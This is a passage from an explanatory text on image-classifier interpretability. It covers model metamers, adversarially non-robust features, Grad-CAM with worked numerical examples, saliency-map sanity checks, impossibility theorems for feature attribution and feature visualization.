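Metamers from early layers looked much like the original photographs, and people recognised them. People's recognition fell from stage to stage in all ten networks and was close to chance at the latest stages, where many metamers looked like noise. The networks still classified these metamers as they did the originals. People's wrong answers for the late metamers showed no consistent pattern.

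Training on category labels, reliance on texture and poorly matched activations do not explain why people failed to recognise metamers. Networks that learned without labels gave similar results, as did networks trained on restyled images that make texture a less useful cue. The remaining differences in how well the activations matched did not predict which metamers people recognised.

The two-pixel example suggests another explanation, that leftover noise hides a pattern people would otherwise see. Feather and colleagues tested a similar idea by penalising rough images when making metamers of AlexNet. The smoother metamers were easier to recognise but still much harder than photographs, so noise accounts for at most part of the failure.

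### Why deep features can pass one test and fail the other

The two lines of research seem to conflict on ResNet50. Colin and colleagues found that people could usually pick the photograph that activates one of the network's dictionary elements, and did somewhat better with those from deeper layers. Yet people could hardly recognise metamers from its late layers.

Suppose an element responds to a fine, regular grain that occurs in photographs only on fur. The photographs it responds to most strongly all show furry animals, and people correctly predict that it will respond to another photograph of a furry animal. But an optimiser can produce the grain without the animal, or spread it too thinly for anyone to notice, and the element will respond as before. The element therefore passes the first test, because grain and fur occur together in photographs, but fails the second.

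The forced-choice test uses only photographs, while the metamer test samples from all images with the same activations, of which photographs are a tiny part. The sampling is uneven because gradient descent from noise finds some metamers more easily than others. The set also includes the original photograph, which people can recognise. The results therefore show that a late layer produces the same activations for many images that people can't recognise, but not what fraction of the set those images make up.

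The tests also differ in scope, because a metamer matches every unit at every position. Many of those units have middling values, at which people read single units poorly even in photographs. People can also recognise a layer's metamers even if they can't read any of its features. Feather and colleagues point out that a model which merely copied its input would pass the metamer test. Early layers come close to copying their input, so their recognisable metamers are little evidence of whether people can name what their units detect.

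Readable photographs are thus evidence that there is usually fur in the picture when this element is strongly active. They don't establish that the element responds to the fur rather than to something that accompanies it.

### Predictive patterns that people cannot see

The grain in that example was invented, but work on adversarial examples provides good evidence that real image collections contain such patterns. Adversarial examples are images with changes that are too small for people to notice but make a network give the wrong label. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, asked whether these changes exploit a malfunction or add something that predicts the label.

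Their definitions make the second possibility precise. Let the label $y$ be +1 or −1, and let a feature $f$ be any function that turns an image into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. The feature is useful if it tends to agree with the label, and robustly useful if it still does after an adversary has made the worst small change $\delta$ to each image:

$$\mathbb{E}[\,y\,f(x)\,]\ge\rho>0,\qquad \mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta}\,y\,f(x+\delta)\Big]\ge\gamma>0.$$

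Suppose a visible feature takes the values +1 and −1 and agrees with the label in 80% of images. Its usefulness is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. If a small change to the pixels can shift the feature by only 0.2, its usefulness falls to 0.4 at worst, which is still positive, so the feature is robust. A faint pattern that agrees with the label in 90% of images has a usefulness of 0.8. But because the pattern has so little contrast, the same small change may shift it by 2, which lowers its usefulness to −1.2. Ordinary training selects for usefulness alone, so it favours the faint pattern.

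To see whether such patterns exist in real photographs, Ilyas and colleagues built training sets in which the labels look wrong. They took a photograph, chose a different category, and changed the pixels slightly until an ordinary network assigned the photograph to that category. They then gave the changed photograph that category's label, so a picture that still looks like a dog might be labelled "frog". They trained a new network from scratch on these images and tested it on untouched photographs with their true labels.

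| Training images | CIFAR-10, % correct | Restricted ImageNet, % correct |
|---|---|---|
| Original photographs and labels | 95.3 | 96.6 |
| Altered photographs, target chosen at random | 63.3 | 87.9 |
| Altered photographs, target fixed by the true category | 43.7 | 64.4 |

CIFAR-10 is a collection of small photographs in ten categories, so guessing would give 10%. The lowest score, 43.7%, is the most convincing because in that version every dog is labelled "frog", every cat "deer", and so on. A network that learned from what people see would call real dogs frogs and score close to zero. The new network could reach 43.7% only by learning something in the invisible changes that also occurs in ordinary pictures of the labelled category. The evidence from random targets is a little weaker, because Gabriel Goh found that visible features leak into the altered images and account for a small part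 of the accuracy.

In another experiment from the same paper, the researchers adjusted one photograph until its activations in the network's second-to-last layer matched those of an unrelated photograph, then gave it the unrelated photograph's label. The result is a metamer that began as a photograph instead of noise. It still looked mostly like the starting photograph, yet networks trained on such images did well on ordinary ones.

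Later work has narrowed the conclusion without overturning it. Preetum Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples that do not fool other networks and from which a new network learns nothing useful. In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) reproduced the original result, then sorted adversarial changes into two kinds. They count a change as using a pattern in the data if it also sways other networks of the same design trained from different random starts, and as a bug if it sways only the network under attack. Bugs were fragile. After random flipping, cropping, rotation and recolouring, 95% of ordinary adversarial images kept their false label, compared with only 4% of the images built to fool a single network. Of those single-network images, 86% returned to the correct label. Very weak attacks relied considerably on bugs, while stronger ones mostly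 used patterns in the data. Crawford and colleagues expect a continuum between the two kinds.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, object that a pattern can predict labels without being informative in any wider sense. They trained networks on images that carried only the invisible patterns and compared them with networks trained on ordinary images. On a small version of ImageNet, a network that learned from labels kept 65% of the usual accuracy, but one that learned by restoring noisy images kept 14%. With images that carried the visible, robust features, the figures were 88% and 86%. Li and colleagues conclude that the invisible patterns are shortcuts tied to one way of learning.

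That may well be right, but it makes little difference to someone who wants to know what a particular classifier relies on. Snow was also a shortcut, and the wolf classifier used it, but a viewer can think of snow. If a classifier is picking up a faint grain in a patch of fur, a heatmap could correctly mark the patch, and the viewer would list fur, colour and texture as candidates without including the grain. Ilyas and colleagues conclude that as long as networks rely on such patterns, explanations cannot be both meaningful to people and faithful to the network. This seems slightly too strong, since an explanation could still mark the right place and include a note that the property there is invisible to people. But if a network relies on such patterns, an explanation that names only visible properties cannot be complete.

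### Whether training can remove the problem

Adversarial training is the most direct remedy. At each step, the training program searches for a small change to the image that pushes the network towards a wrong label, then trains the network on the changed image with the right label. Patterns that a small change can reverse therefore stop being useful.

Feather and colleagues found that adversarial training made the metamers of ResNet50 and AlexNet clearly easier for people to recognise. Random changes of the same size did not help, so training on noisy images in general does not explain the benefit. Metamers from late layers were still harder to recognise than photographs in every network they tested, and the 16-way task overstates how recognisable they are, since people can often pick the right icon for a badly distorted picture.

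Networks that resist attack better do not reliably have more recognisable metamers. Among 25 adversarially trained networks, the correlation between resistance and recognisability was 0.31, which was not significant. Two modified versions of AlexNet resisted attacks equally well, but one had metamers that were much easier to recognise, mainly those from its middle layers. That version blurs its maps before shrinking them, which prevents fine detail from turning into false coarse patterns. The other begins with fixed filters modelled on the visual cortex and adds noise during training.

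Cleaning the training images does not replace adversarial training. Ilyas and colleagues also made a training set that kept only the features an adversarially trained network uses, and reported that ordinary training on it produced a fairly robust network. When Crawford and colleagues repeated this with a stronger attack, the network classified 2.0% of the attacked images correctly, compared with 61.6% for a network with adversarial training. They found that the cleaned images still contained fragile patterns.

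### Quirks of single networks

Much of what people fail to recognise is peculiar to one network. Feather and colleagues showed each network's metamers to the other networks, which generally also failed to recognise those from the late layers of the standard ResNet50. Across 219 stages of visual networks, people and other networks largely recognised the same metamers. Other networks were better at recognising metamers from adversarially trained networks, which suggests that this training removes such peculiarities.

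If quirks are the problem, matching several networks at once should help, because one network will usually constrain what another ignores. In the two-pixel example, a unit from a second network might double the first pixel instead of the second. The original image (8, 1) gives this unit a value of 17, but the metamer (4, 3) gives it 11. Only (8, 1) gives both units their original values.

Lukas, Mueller and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers*, tried this with real networks. Their program ran for 40,000 steps, cycling through the networks and taking ten steps towards matching each in turn. A set of four convolutional networks (two ResNets, AlexNet and ConvNeXt-B) produced late metamers that were much more recognisable than those from a single network. Across their experiments, other networks classified about 42% of late metamers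 correctly on average, compared with usually less than 20% in earlier work.

This study had no human participants, so its numbers measure recognition by networks. Recognition by networks was associated with recognition by people in the 2023 experiments, but those used metamers of single networks. "Late" here also means 80% of the way through the network, whereas people had done worst at the very end. Recognition could also improve simply because there are more numbers to match, which, as in the example with two units, pulls the image back towards the original whether or not the networks have quirks. The result for transformers counts against that explanation, because a set of four ordinary transformers also had more numbers to match and its late metamers stayed hard to recognise.

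Networks of the same design may share some quirks. Ono, Yamashita and colleagues (2026), in *Family-Constrained Metamers Reveal Symmetric and Antisymmetric Organization of Visual Encoding Models*, grouped 80 networks into 15 families, such as ResNet and VGG, and fitted each network to predict people's brain responses to photographs. They then made images that preserved these predictions for a whole family at once. On a scale where 1 is the typical difference between two unrelated photographs, the error was 0.09 within the family and 0.41 in other families. Part of that gap arises because the method optimised the images for the same networks that gave the lower figure. Still, an image that preserves one family's predictions often fails to preserve another's, so a mixed set of networks like the one Lukas and colleagues used is probably a better filter for quirks than several versions of one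 design.

If other networks lack a quirk, the task does not require it, and another training run might not reproduce it. An explanation that depends on such a quirk may be correct for one network but not apply to its replacement.

### Do unnatural images matter?

No camera will ever produce a late-layer metamer, so it is fair to ask whether a classifier's behaviour on one has any bearing on its use. Feather and colleagues grant part of this. They note that networks often resemble people in their judgements of natural images and diverge on images far from the training data, especially ones derived from the network itself. Training selects one of many functions that fit the photographs about equally well, and these functions can differ wildly elsewhere. A quirk that shows up only in synthetic images may never affect a prediction on a real one. (Feature visualizations, which start from noise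 as well, face the same objection.)

The relabelled-image experiment counters much of the objection. A network trained on artificial images could classify ordinary photographs using patterns that people couldn't see in the training images. So ordinary photographs contain at least some invisible patterns, and networks learn them. The experiment doesn't show how much an ordinary network depends on these patterns when visible features are also available. The network scored 63.3% from the invisible patterns alone, but that doesn't mean they account for two thirds of the usual 95.3%.

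Another test of the objection uses images that stay close to real photographs. In *MAME*, Kamao, Ono and colleagues (2026) changed photographs along directions derived from an adversarially trained ResNet50, using texture statistics that record which units in a layer respond together. Participants saw the original and the changed version for 200 milliseconds each, then one of the two again, and said which it was. A program adjusted the size of the change after each answer to find the point at which people began to notice it.

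People were less sensitive to changes in the statistics of an early layer than to changes in those of a late one. Kamao and colleagues take this as a sign that the network is less like human vision in its early processing, whereas the metamer experiments found late layers less like human vision. The two results are compatible because late metamers reveal differences that people need but the layer does not register, while this experiment looked for differences that the layer registers but people overlook. It also used only one network, whose training had probably already improved its late layers, and it measured whether people noticed a change, not whether they recognised an object. It did, however, find a mismatch in images very close to ordinary photographs.

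How much the objection matters therefore depends on the claim. If the claim is only that a classifier tends to answer "wolf" for photographs with snow, the classifier's response to patterned noise is irrelevant. But the claim that it relies on the snow itself is also a prediction about what happens when the snow stays and something else changes. A hospital or factory might switch to a camera or compression setting that leaves every visible object intact but removes a faint pattern. A classifier that depended on the pattern could then start to fail on pictures that look the same to its users.

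## What heatmaps show and what they leave out

Heatmaps show where a classifier's evidence is but not what it is, because of how explainers compute them. Grad-CAM is the easiest explainer to follow because its formula is short enough to work through by hand.

### Grad-CAM step by step

Grad-CAM combines a late layer's activation maps with gradients, which measure how fast a score changes when each activation rises slightly. In *Grad-CAM*, Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues chose the last convolutional layer because its units respond to complex patterns, such as parts of objects, and its maps still record where those patterns are. The fully connected layers after it lose this location information.

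The user picks a category $c$, such as "husky", and the program takes the network's score for it, $y^c$, before the network converts its scores into probabilities. The program computes the gradient of $y^c$ with respect to every value in every map $A^k$. It then averages these gradients over the $Z$ positions of each map, which gives one weight per channel:

$$\alpha_k^c=\frac{1}{Z}\sum_i\sum_j\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}.$$

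Next it multiplies each map by its weight, adds up the results and sets negative values to zero:

$$L^c=\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k\alpha_k^c A^k\Big).$$

Finally, it enlarges this small grid to the size of the photograph by interpolating between neighbouring values, and overlays the result in colour.

Take a layer with two channels of 2 by 2 positions:

$$A^1=\begin{pmatrix}4&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad A^2=\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0&2\end{pmatrix}$$

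Suppose the gradients average 0.5 for channel 1 and −0.25 for channel 2, so that activity in channel 1 raises the husky score and activity in channel 2 lowers it. Then

$$0.5A^1-0.25A^2=\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\0&-0.5\end{pmatrix},\qquad L^{\text{husky}}=\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

The viewer sees a warm patch over the top left of the photograph and nothing elsewhere.

### Two networks with the same heatmap

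Suppose the top left of the photograph shows the husky's ear. In one network, channel 1 responds to the ear's pointed shape. In another, it responds to the texture of the ear's fur. If all the activations and gradients are the same in both networks, the heatmaps are identical, because the formula uses nothing else. This layer's activations and gradients don't show which pattern activated the channel. The heatmap therefore identifies the region but can't show whether the channel responded to shape or texture there, and a sharper map of the same kind would have the same limitation.

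Given a photograph of a husky with folded ears, the shape network's channel would not respond, while the texture network's channel would respond as before. A viewer could therefore tell the networks apart by comparing heatmaps for photographs in which only one of the two features is present. But the viewer would first have to think of both shape and texture as candidates, then find or make such photographs. Some methods are instead designed to link the highlighted region to a named concept.

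### What the calculation discards

Grad-CAM also loses some information about place, because averaging the gradients hides how the score's sensitivity varies across a map. Channel 1's gradients could be 0 at the top left, 1 at the top right and 0.5 at each of the other two positions, and still average 0.5. Grad-CAM would highlight the top left as before, although a slight change in the activation there would not affect the score. This can happen in VGG and AlexNet, which have several fully connected layers before the scores. Networks that compute the scores directly from each map's average, such as ResNets, avoid the problem because the gradient is the same at every position in a map.

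The ReLU removes evidence against the category. Selvaraju and colleagues included it because they wanted only the features that favour the category, and their maps located objects less well without it. In the example, it sets the −0.5 at the bottom right to zero. If the husky score is the weighted sum of the activations, it equals 2 − 0.5 = 1.5. A photograph without the pattern at the bottom right would score 2 but have the same heatmap. Opposing contributions at the same place can also cancel. If one channel adds 2 and another subtracts 2, the map shows nothing there, even though removing either pattern would change the score.

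The map is also coarse. VGG's last convolutional layer has maps of 14 by 14 positions, so each position corresponds to a block 16 pixels wide in a photograph 224 pixels wide. The smooth outline that a viewer sees comes from interpolation. The pattern responsible for a highlighted block may even lie outside it. A value in AlexNet's fifth layer depends on a square 163 pixels wide, so the pattern behind it could be anywhere in an area about half the size of the photograph.

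Selvaraju and colleagues acknowledged that the coarse map leaves it unclear why the network labelled a cat "tiger cat" in particular. To add detail, they multiplied the map by the output of Guided Backpropagation, a gradient method that discards negative gradients at each ReLU during the backward pass. The combination, called Guided Grad-CAM, highlighted the cat's stripes, pointed ears and eyes.

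### What other heatmaps measure

Gradient maps, integrated gradients and occlusion maps can look alike, but they answer different questions. Take a score that depends on a single pixel. It rises one for one with the pixel's brightness up to a brightness of 1, then stays flat. If the pixel's brightness is 3, the score is 1, and the three methods give these values:

| Heatmap | Question it answers | Value for this pixel |
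|---|---|---|
| Gradient | How fast does the score change if the pixel changes slightly? | 0 |
| Integrated gradients, black baseline | How much of the difference in score between this image and a black one is due to the pixel? | 1 |
| Occlusion, black patch | How far does the score fall if a black patch covers the pixel? | 1 |
| Occlusion, grey patch of brightness 2 | How far does the score fall if a grey patch covers the pixel? | 0 |

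Integrated gradients start from a baseline image $\bar x$, usually black, and move towards the photograph $x$ in small steps. The method averages the gradients of the score $S$ along the way and multiplies the average for each pixel by the distance that the pixel has moved:

$$\mathrm{IG}_j(x)=(x_j-\bar x_j)\int_0^1\frac{\partial S(\bar x+t(x-\bar x))}{\partial x_j}\,dt.$$

In the example, the gradient is 1 for the first third of the path and 0 after that, so the value is 3 × ⅓ = 1.

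All four values are correct, but a viewer would be wrong to conclude from the gradient's 0 that the network ignores the pixel, since blackening the pixel removes the whole score. Integrated gradients with a black baseline give every black pixel a value of 0, because $x_j-\bar x_j$ is 0. The map therefore can't highlight the black pixels of a husky's nose, however much the network relies on them.

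Occlusion, the most direct of the three, is itself a simple way to test a network by changing the image. It requires running the network again for every position of the patch. For Selvaraju and colleagues' example photograph, Grad-CAM produced a very similar map with a small fraction of the computation.

### The randomisation checks of 2018

In the workshop paper *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced trained weights with random ones and recomputed the heatmaps. They reported that the maps stayed similar, both by eye and by measurement, which is part of the evidence that some heatmaps do not depend on a network's weights.

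Sundararajan and Taly (2018), in *A Note about*, defended integrated gradients, which they had helped to invent. They traced the similarity between the trained and random networks' maps to two choices in the analysis. It had ignored signs, so a pixel that counted for the category looked the same as one that counted against it. It had also included black pixels, which always get 0 and so were bound to match. These made up nearly 80% of the pixels in the images, which showed handwritten digits. Once Sundararajan and Taly kept the signs, the correlation between the maps fell to zero. They added that this showed only that the evidence against the method was insufficient, not that the method was trustworthy.

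Later that year, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues addressed these objections in a larger study, *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). They randomised the weights of Inception v3, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet, in 17 steps from the output down, and recomputed the maps after each step. Gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed, but Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM maps did not, even when every weight was random.

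For integrated gradients, the numbers in the heatmap depended on the network's weights much more than what people saw in it did. The signs became unrelated to the originals almost as soon as the top layers were randomized, but people could still make out the bird in the photograph after many more steps. With a black baseline, the method multiplies the photograph by a factor that comes from the network. When that factor is noise, the product is a noisy copy of the photograph in which a viewer can still see the bird.

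Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks on images with shuffled labels, which a network can only memorise. Guided Backpropagation still marked most of a handwritten digit as counting towards its label. An edge detector, which uses no network, produced pictures very similar to some of the heatmaps. A viewer who expects a network to rely on a bird's outline could take such a picture as confirmation.

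These results cast doubt on the stripes and pointed ears in Guided Grad-CAM, because its fine detail comes from Guided Backpropagation. The likely cause is the way Guided Backpropagation alters gradients. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) compared eight methods and found that all those that leave the gradients unmodified were sensitive to the weights.

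### What the checks can still show

Later papers questioned what failing or passing the check means. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that the choice of images influenced the results. If an image contains a single centred object, an untrained network's map may highlight the object because it stands out from the background, while a trained network's map highlights it because the object determines the label. The two maps then agree even if the method depends on the weights.

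To distinguish between these explanations, Yona and Greenfeld combined pairs of photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, into images whose label depended on only one of the two. Guided Backpropagation highlighted both halves for an untrained network but only the espresso for the trained one. They judged this by eye from examples, which is weak evidence of how well the method works in general, but a clear difference in a few cases is enough to refute the claim that its maps never depend on the weights. Yona and Greenfeld accept the principle behind the check but suspect that it is too easy to pass to help choose between methods.

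Their result also does not show that Guided Backpropagation is good at explaining why a network predicted a particular category. Selvaraju and colleagues had found that its maps for "cat" and "dog" were nearly identical in a photograph containing both animals. A method's maps can reflect which objects a network has learned to ignore without separating the evidence for one category from the evidence for another.

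Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, showed that the randomization check rewards maps for changing as much as possible, so random noise scores best. Gradient maps of ReLU networks resemble noise, which may partly explain their good results.

A faithful map should also keep some of its structure when only the upper layers are randomised. If the lower layers do not respond to the surface of a lake, the layers above them cannot either, so the map should stay blank there. Large activations in the lower layers also tend to stay influential. If one group of activations is at least ten times as strong as another of the same size, then by Binder and colleagues' theorem, the weaker group will contribute more to the next unit at most about 3% of the time when the weights are random. Many networks also have shortcut connections that bypass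 a layer. When the researchers randomised one layer of a ResNet-34, the category scores stayed correlated with the original ones, so a faithful map should have changed little.

Binder and colleagues then compared the methods by blurring the regions that each map ranked highest and recording how far the network's score fell. Across 1,000 ImageNet photographs, Guided Backpropagation clearly outperformed both plain gradients and integrated gradients, although it had ranked below them in the randomisation check. This test has a weakness too, since blurred photographs are unlike those the network was trained on. They conclude that researchers should use the randomisation check only to pass or fail methods, not to rank those that pass.

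Hedström and colleagues (2023), in *Sanity Checks Revisited*, proposed two changes to the randomisation check, which *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2024) presents again. One averages over repeated samples to reduce the influence of noise. The other, instead of comparing maps, measures how much more complex the explanation becomes when all the weights are random. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a checklist for researchers, recommends reporting at least one randomisation check and advises against basing strong claims about a model on a method that is largely insensitive to the model's weights.

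Passing the check still leaves many questions unanswered. In *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality*, Cedro and Chlebus (2026) randomised ten layers at a time in several networks. The maps from all five methods they used, including Grad-CAM and integrated gradients, changed moderately to strongly. They also measured how well the maps matched regions that people had marked. If the marked region in an image contained n pixels, they took the n hottest pixels in the map and calculated the share that fell inside the region.

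On photographs of pets, Grad-CAM scored at most 46%, with a ResNet-50 that classified almost perfectly. The animals filled about 30% of the image on average, so a random ranking would have scored about the same. On X-rays of collapsed lungs, where the marked region averaged 1.4% of the image, no method scored above 3.3%, although most of the networks classified fairly well.

Such low scores have several possible causes. The network may rely on something outside the marked region, as the wolf classifier relied on snow. It may rely on a small part of the object, such as a pet's face, in which case many of the other pixels needed to fill the quota will fall outside that region. Or the map may misrepresent what the network relies on. The score alone can't distinguish these cases, so it measures neither faithfulness nor reliance on the right evidence.

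### When a heatmap is no better than a guess

People often use heatmaps to predict how a network's output would change if part of an image changed, for example whether it would still classify an X-ray as diseased without the hospital's watermark. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that one family of methods can be no better than guessing for such predictions. The family includes integrated gradients and SHAP, which divides the network's score among pixels by their average contribution across many combinations of pixels.

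The methods in this family have two properties. A method is complete if the values $\Phi_j$ that it gives to the pixels always add up to the difference between the score for the image and the average score for the baseline images:

$$\sum_j\Phi_j=f(x)-\mathbb{E}[f(\bar x)].$$

Suppose the score is a sum of functions that each depend on one pixel, $f(x)=f_1(x_1)+f_2(x_2)+\dots$. A method is linear if it then gives each pixel the value it would get if that pixel's function were the whole model.

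A single-pixel example shows the trouble these two properties cause, although both sound desirable. Suppose the pixel's brightness is 0.5 and the baseline is black. The table gives the scores of four possible networks at different brightnesses, and each network's score changes linearly between the listed values.

| Network | Score at 0 | Score at 0.25 | Score at 0.5 | Score at 0.75 | Heatmap value | Effect of brightening the pixel |
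|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.45 | 0.3 | score rises |
| B | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | no change |
| C | 0 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.3 | score falls |
| D | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0 | score rises |

Completeness requires the heatmap value to equal the score at 0.5 minus the score at 0. Networks A, B and C therefore get the same value, although they respond to a brighter pixel in three different ways. Network D gets 0, so a viewer would probably conclude that the pixel is irrelevant, yet D's score responds to brightening twice as strongly as A's. Linearity extends the example to whole images. If a network's score depends on only one of many pixels, that pixel must get the same value as in the table.

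The theorem concerns a user who wants to decide between two descriptions of how the score behaves near an image, such as "it rises" and "it falls", from the heatmap values alone. Specificity is the chance that the user correctly keeps the first description when it is true, and sensitivity is the chance that the user correctly rejects it when the second is true. Both are worst cases over all networks that fit the description. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that for any complete and linear method and any decision rule,

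$$\text{specificity}+\text{sensitivity}\le 1.$$

Tossing a coin gives 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, so no rule has a better guarantee than the coin. The proof requires a baseline some distance from the image and a class of models flexible enough to contain functions like those in the table. Networks with ReLUs are easily flexible enough.

This is a worst-case result, and training may never produce networks as awkward as C and D. Bilodeau and colleagues partly address this with a second proof, which shows that the heatmap value has the wrong sign in at least a quarter of cases, averaged over a family of very simple one-variable models. They also trained ten convolutional networks on each of three collections of small images, then used the heatmap values to infer whether brightening a pixel would raise the score and whether the pixel had an unusually large effect. Inferences from integrated gradients and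 SHAP were about as accurate as guessing.

The theorem does not cover plain gradients, SmoothGrad (which averages gradients over noisy copies of an image), LIME or Grad-CAM. Grad-CAM is excluded because its values need not add up to a difference in scores, especially after the ReLU has removed the negative ones. Bilodeau and colleagues also prove that the gradient always gives the right answer for small enough changes. That result is little help in predicting what happens when grass replaces snow, because the replacement changes thousands of pixels by a lot.

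In the experiments on images, the gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME also did about as well as guessing. But the researchers tested single pixels, and people usually read a heatmap by region, so this is weaker evidence against heatmaps than it sounds. The theorem extends to groups of pixels, but the experiments did not test them.

Making a change and running the network again is a more reliable way to learn how the network responds to it. Assuming a limit on how fast the output can vary, Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that about 20,000 runs would detect a network's sensitivity to a ten-pixel watermark more than 90% of the time, with no false alarms.

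### Why husky, and why not shih-tzu?

Even a correct heatmap may answer a different question from the viewer's. *Rethinking Saliency Maps* (Elisha, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes pointwise questions, such as "why husky?", from contrastive ones, such as "why husky and not shih-tzu?", and classes Grad-CAM, Guided Backpropagation and integrated gradients as pointwise methods. But a network with many categories outputs "husky" because that category scores higher than all the others, and a pointwise map leaves out this comparison.

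The earlier example shows how much the two answers can differ. For "husky", channel 1 had a weight of 0.5 and channel 2 a weight of −0.25. Suppose the weights for "shih-tzu" are 0.5 and −1.25, and each score is again the weighted sum of the activations. The husky score is still 1.5, and the shih-tzu score is 0.5 × 4 − 1.25 × 2 = −0.5, which is 2 lower.

Selvaraju and colleagues note that Grad-CAM works for any quantity that has gradients, so it can also explain the difference between two scores. The weights then subtract:

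$$\mathrm{ReLU}\big((0.5-0.5)A^1+(-0.25+1.25)A^2\big)=\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0&2\end{pmatrix}$$

The husky map highlighted the top left, but the pattern there raises both scores equally, so it doesn't affect the choice between the two breeds. The entire difference comes from the bottom right, where the pattern lowers the husky score slightly and the shih-tzu score much more. The husky map left that area blank because the pattern lowers the husky score. The map contains no error, but a viewer who used it to explain why husky scored higher than shih-tzu would pick the wrong part of the photograph.

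The breadth of the category also matters. Elisha and colleagues separate questions about one class, such as "why husky?", from questions about a group, such as "why dog?". Fur texture could help a network tell a husky from a shih-tzu but be irrelevant to whether the animal is a dog or a cat. If a map highlights the fur and its caption omits the question, viewers can't tell which distinction the fur helps the network make. The wolf classifier didn't have this ambiguity because it had only two categories, so evidence for "wolf" was always evidence against "husky".

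Most faithfulness tests would miss this kind of misreading. They remove the pixels a map ranks highest and track the score of a single category, so a map for "husky" can do well and still be useless for comparing a husky with a shih-tzu. Elisha and colleagues propose blacking out 10% to 90% of the pixels, in the order the map ranks them, and instead tracking the difference between the two categories' probabilities.

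## What synthetic images of a feature show

Heatmaps don't show which property of a highlighted region affects the prediction. Feature visualizations, which are synthetic images optimised to activate one unit, are meant to show this. They should present the pattern that drives the unit without the other contents of a photograph. For example, the image should contain snow if the unit responds to snow, but only a pale, smooth pattern if the unit responds to anything pale and smooth.

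### Climbing from noise

*Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) writes the goal as a search for the image $x^*$ with the highest activation $f(x)$, which for a whole channel is usually the average of its map:

$$x^*=\arg\max_x f(x).$$

There are far too many images to try them all, so the program starts with random noise and repeatedly changes every pixel a little in the direction that raises the activation:

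$$x\leftarrow x+\eta\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x},$$

where $\eta$ sets the size of each step. As with metamers, the network's weights stay fixed and only the pixels change. The program finds a local maximum, which may not be the highest one.

The filter that detects vertical edges has the weights −1, 0 and 1 in each row. Brightening a pixel on the right raises its output and brightening one on the left lowers it, so each step darkens the left column and brightens the right one. If brightness runs from 0 to 9 and one row of the noise is (5, 3, 4), steps of size 1 change the row to (4, 3, 5), then (3, 3, 6). After five steps it is (0, 3, 9), and the outer pixels have reached the limits of the range.

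The result shows a dark-to-bright edge, but with the greatest possible contrast, which real edges seldom have. The 3 in the middle is left over from the noise, because the filter ignores that column. *VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) hides such leftovers by making the image transparent wherever it mattered little to the optimisation.

### How constraints shape the picture

*Probing the Probes* (2025) notes that unconstrained gradient ascent in a deep network often produces fine-grained artifacts like those in adversarial examples. These artifacts may accurately show what a unit responds to. Ilyas and colleagues showed that networks use patterns people can't see, and a unit that responds to such a pattern should have a visualization that looks like noise. But viewers can't interpret such an image, so researchers add constraints that push it towards something recognizable.

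Some constraints are penalties. *SALVE* (2025), which visualises dictionary elements, penalises large pixel values and total variation, the sum of the absolute differences between neighbouring pixels. Suppose a unit's activation is 10 for a row of fine stripes, (0, 9, 0, 9), and 8 for a single edge, (0, 0, 9, 9). The stripes have a total variation of 27 and the edge has 9. If the penalty is 0.2 times the total variation, the stripes score 10 − 5.4 = 4.6 and the edge scores 8 − 1.8 = 6.2. The program would therefore show an edge, although the stripes activate the unit more.

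Most programs also shift, rotate or rescale the image at random before each step, so patterns that work only at one exact alignment of the pixels bring no lasting gain. It is also common to build the image from waves instead of pixels. *Feature Accentuation* (2024) explains that this lets researchers suppress the finest waves and leads the search to more natural-looking maxima. A method called MACO goes further and sets the strength of every wave to its strength in a typical photograph, so the program can only move the waves relative to each other.

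Image generators impose the strongest constraint. *DEXTER* (2025) adjusts a text prompt until the picture that Stable Diffusion makes from it strongly activates the chosen unit. Such pictures look realistic whatever the unit responds to. Görgün and colleagues object that nobody can tell which parts of them come from the network and which from the generator. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) adds that using a prompt to specify an image loses information, and that older, hand-made constraints can introduce their own biases. For a unit that detects pale, smooth areas, a generator might well produce a snowfield, and a viewer would then conclude that the unit detects snow, the same mistake as with the wolf classifier's heatmap.

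Even when to stop optimizing a synthetic image is partly a matter of taste. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) say there is no principled way to choose the number of steps. For one of their figures, they used whichever number looked best, from 6 to 512.

### Causes and companions

Chris Olah, Alexander Mordvintsev and Ludwig Schubert published the most widely used version of the method in 2017. They also gave the main argument for preferring it to photographs, which is that optimisation separates what causes a unit to activate from what merely correlates with it. A photograph contains both the pattern that drives a unit and whatever usually accompanies that pattern. Dogs' eyes come with dogs' faces, so the nine photographs that activate a unit most strongly may all show faces even if the unit responds only to eyes. An optimised image should include the rest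 of the face only if the face also raises the activation.

If that is right, people who have seen a unit's synthetic images should be good at predicting what the unit will respond to. Two groups of experiments tested this, both using the 2017 method on InceptionV1.

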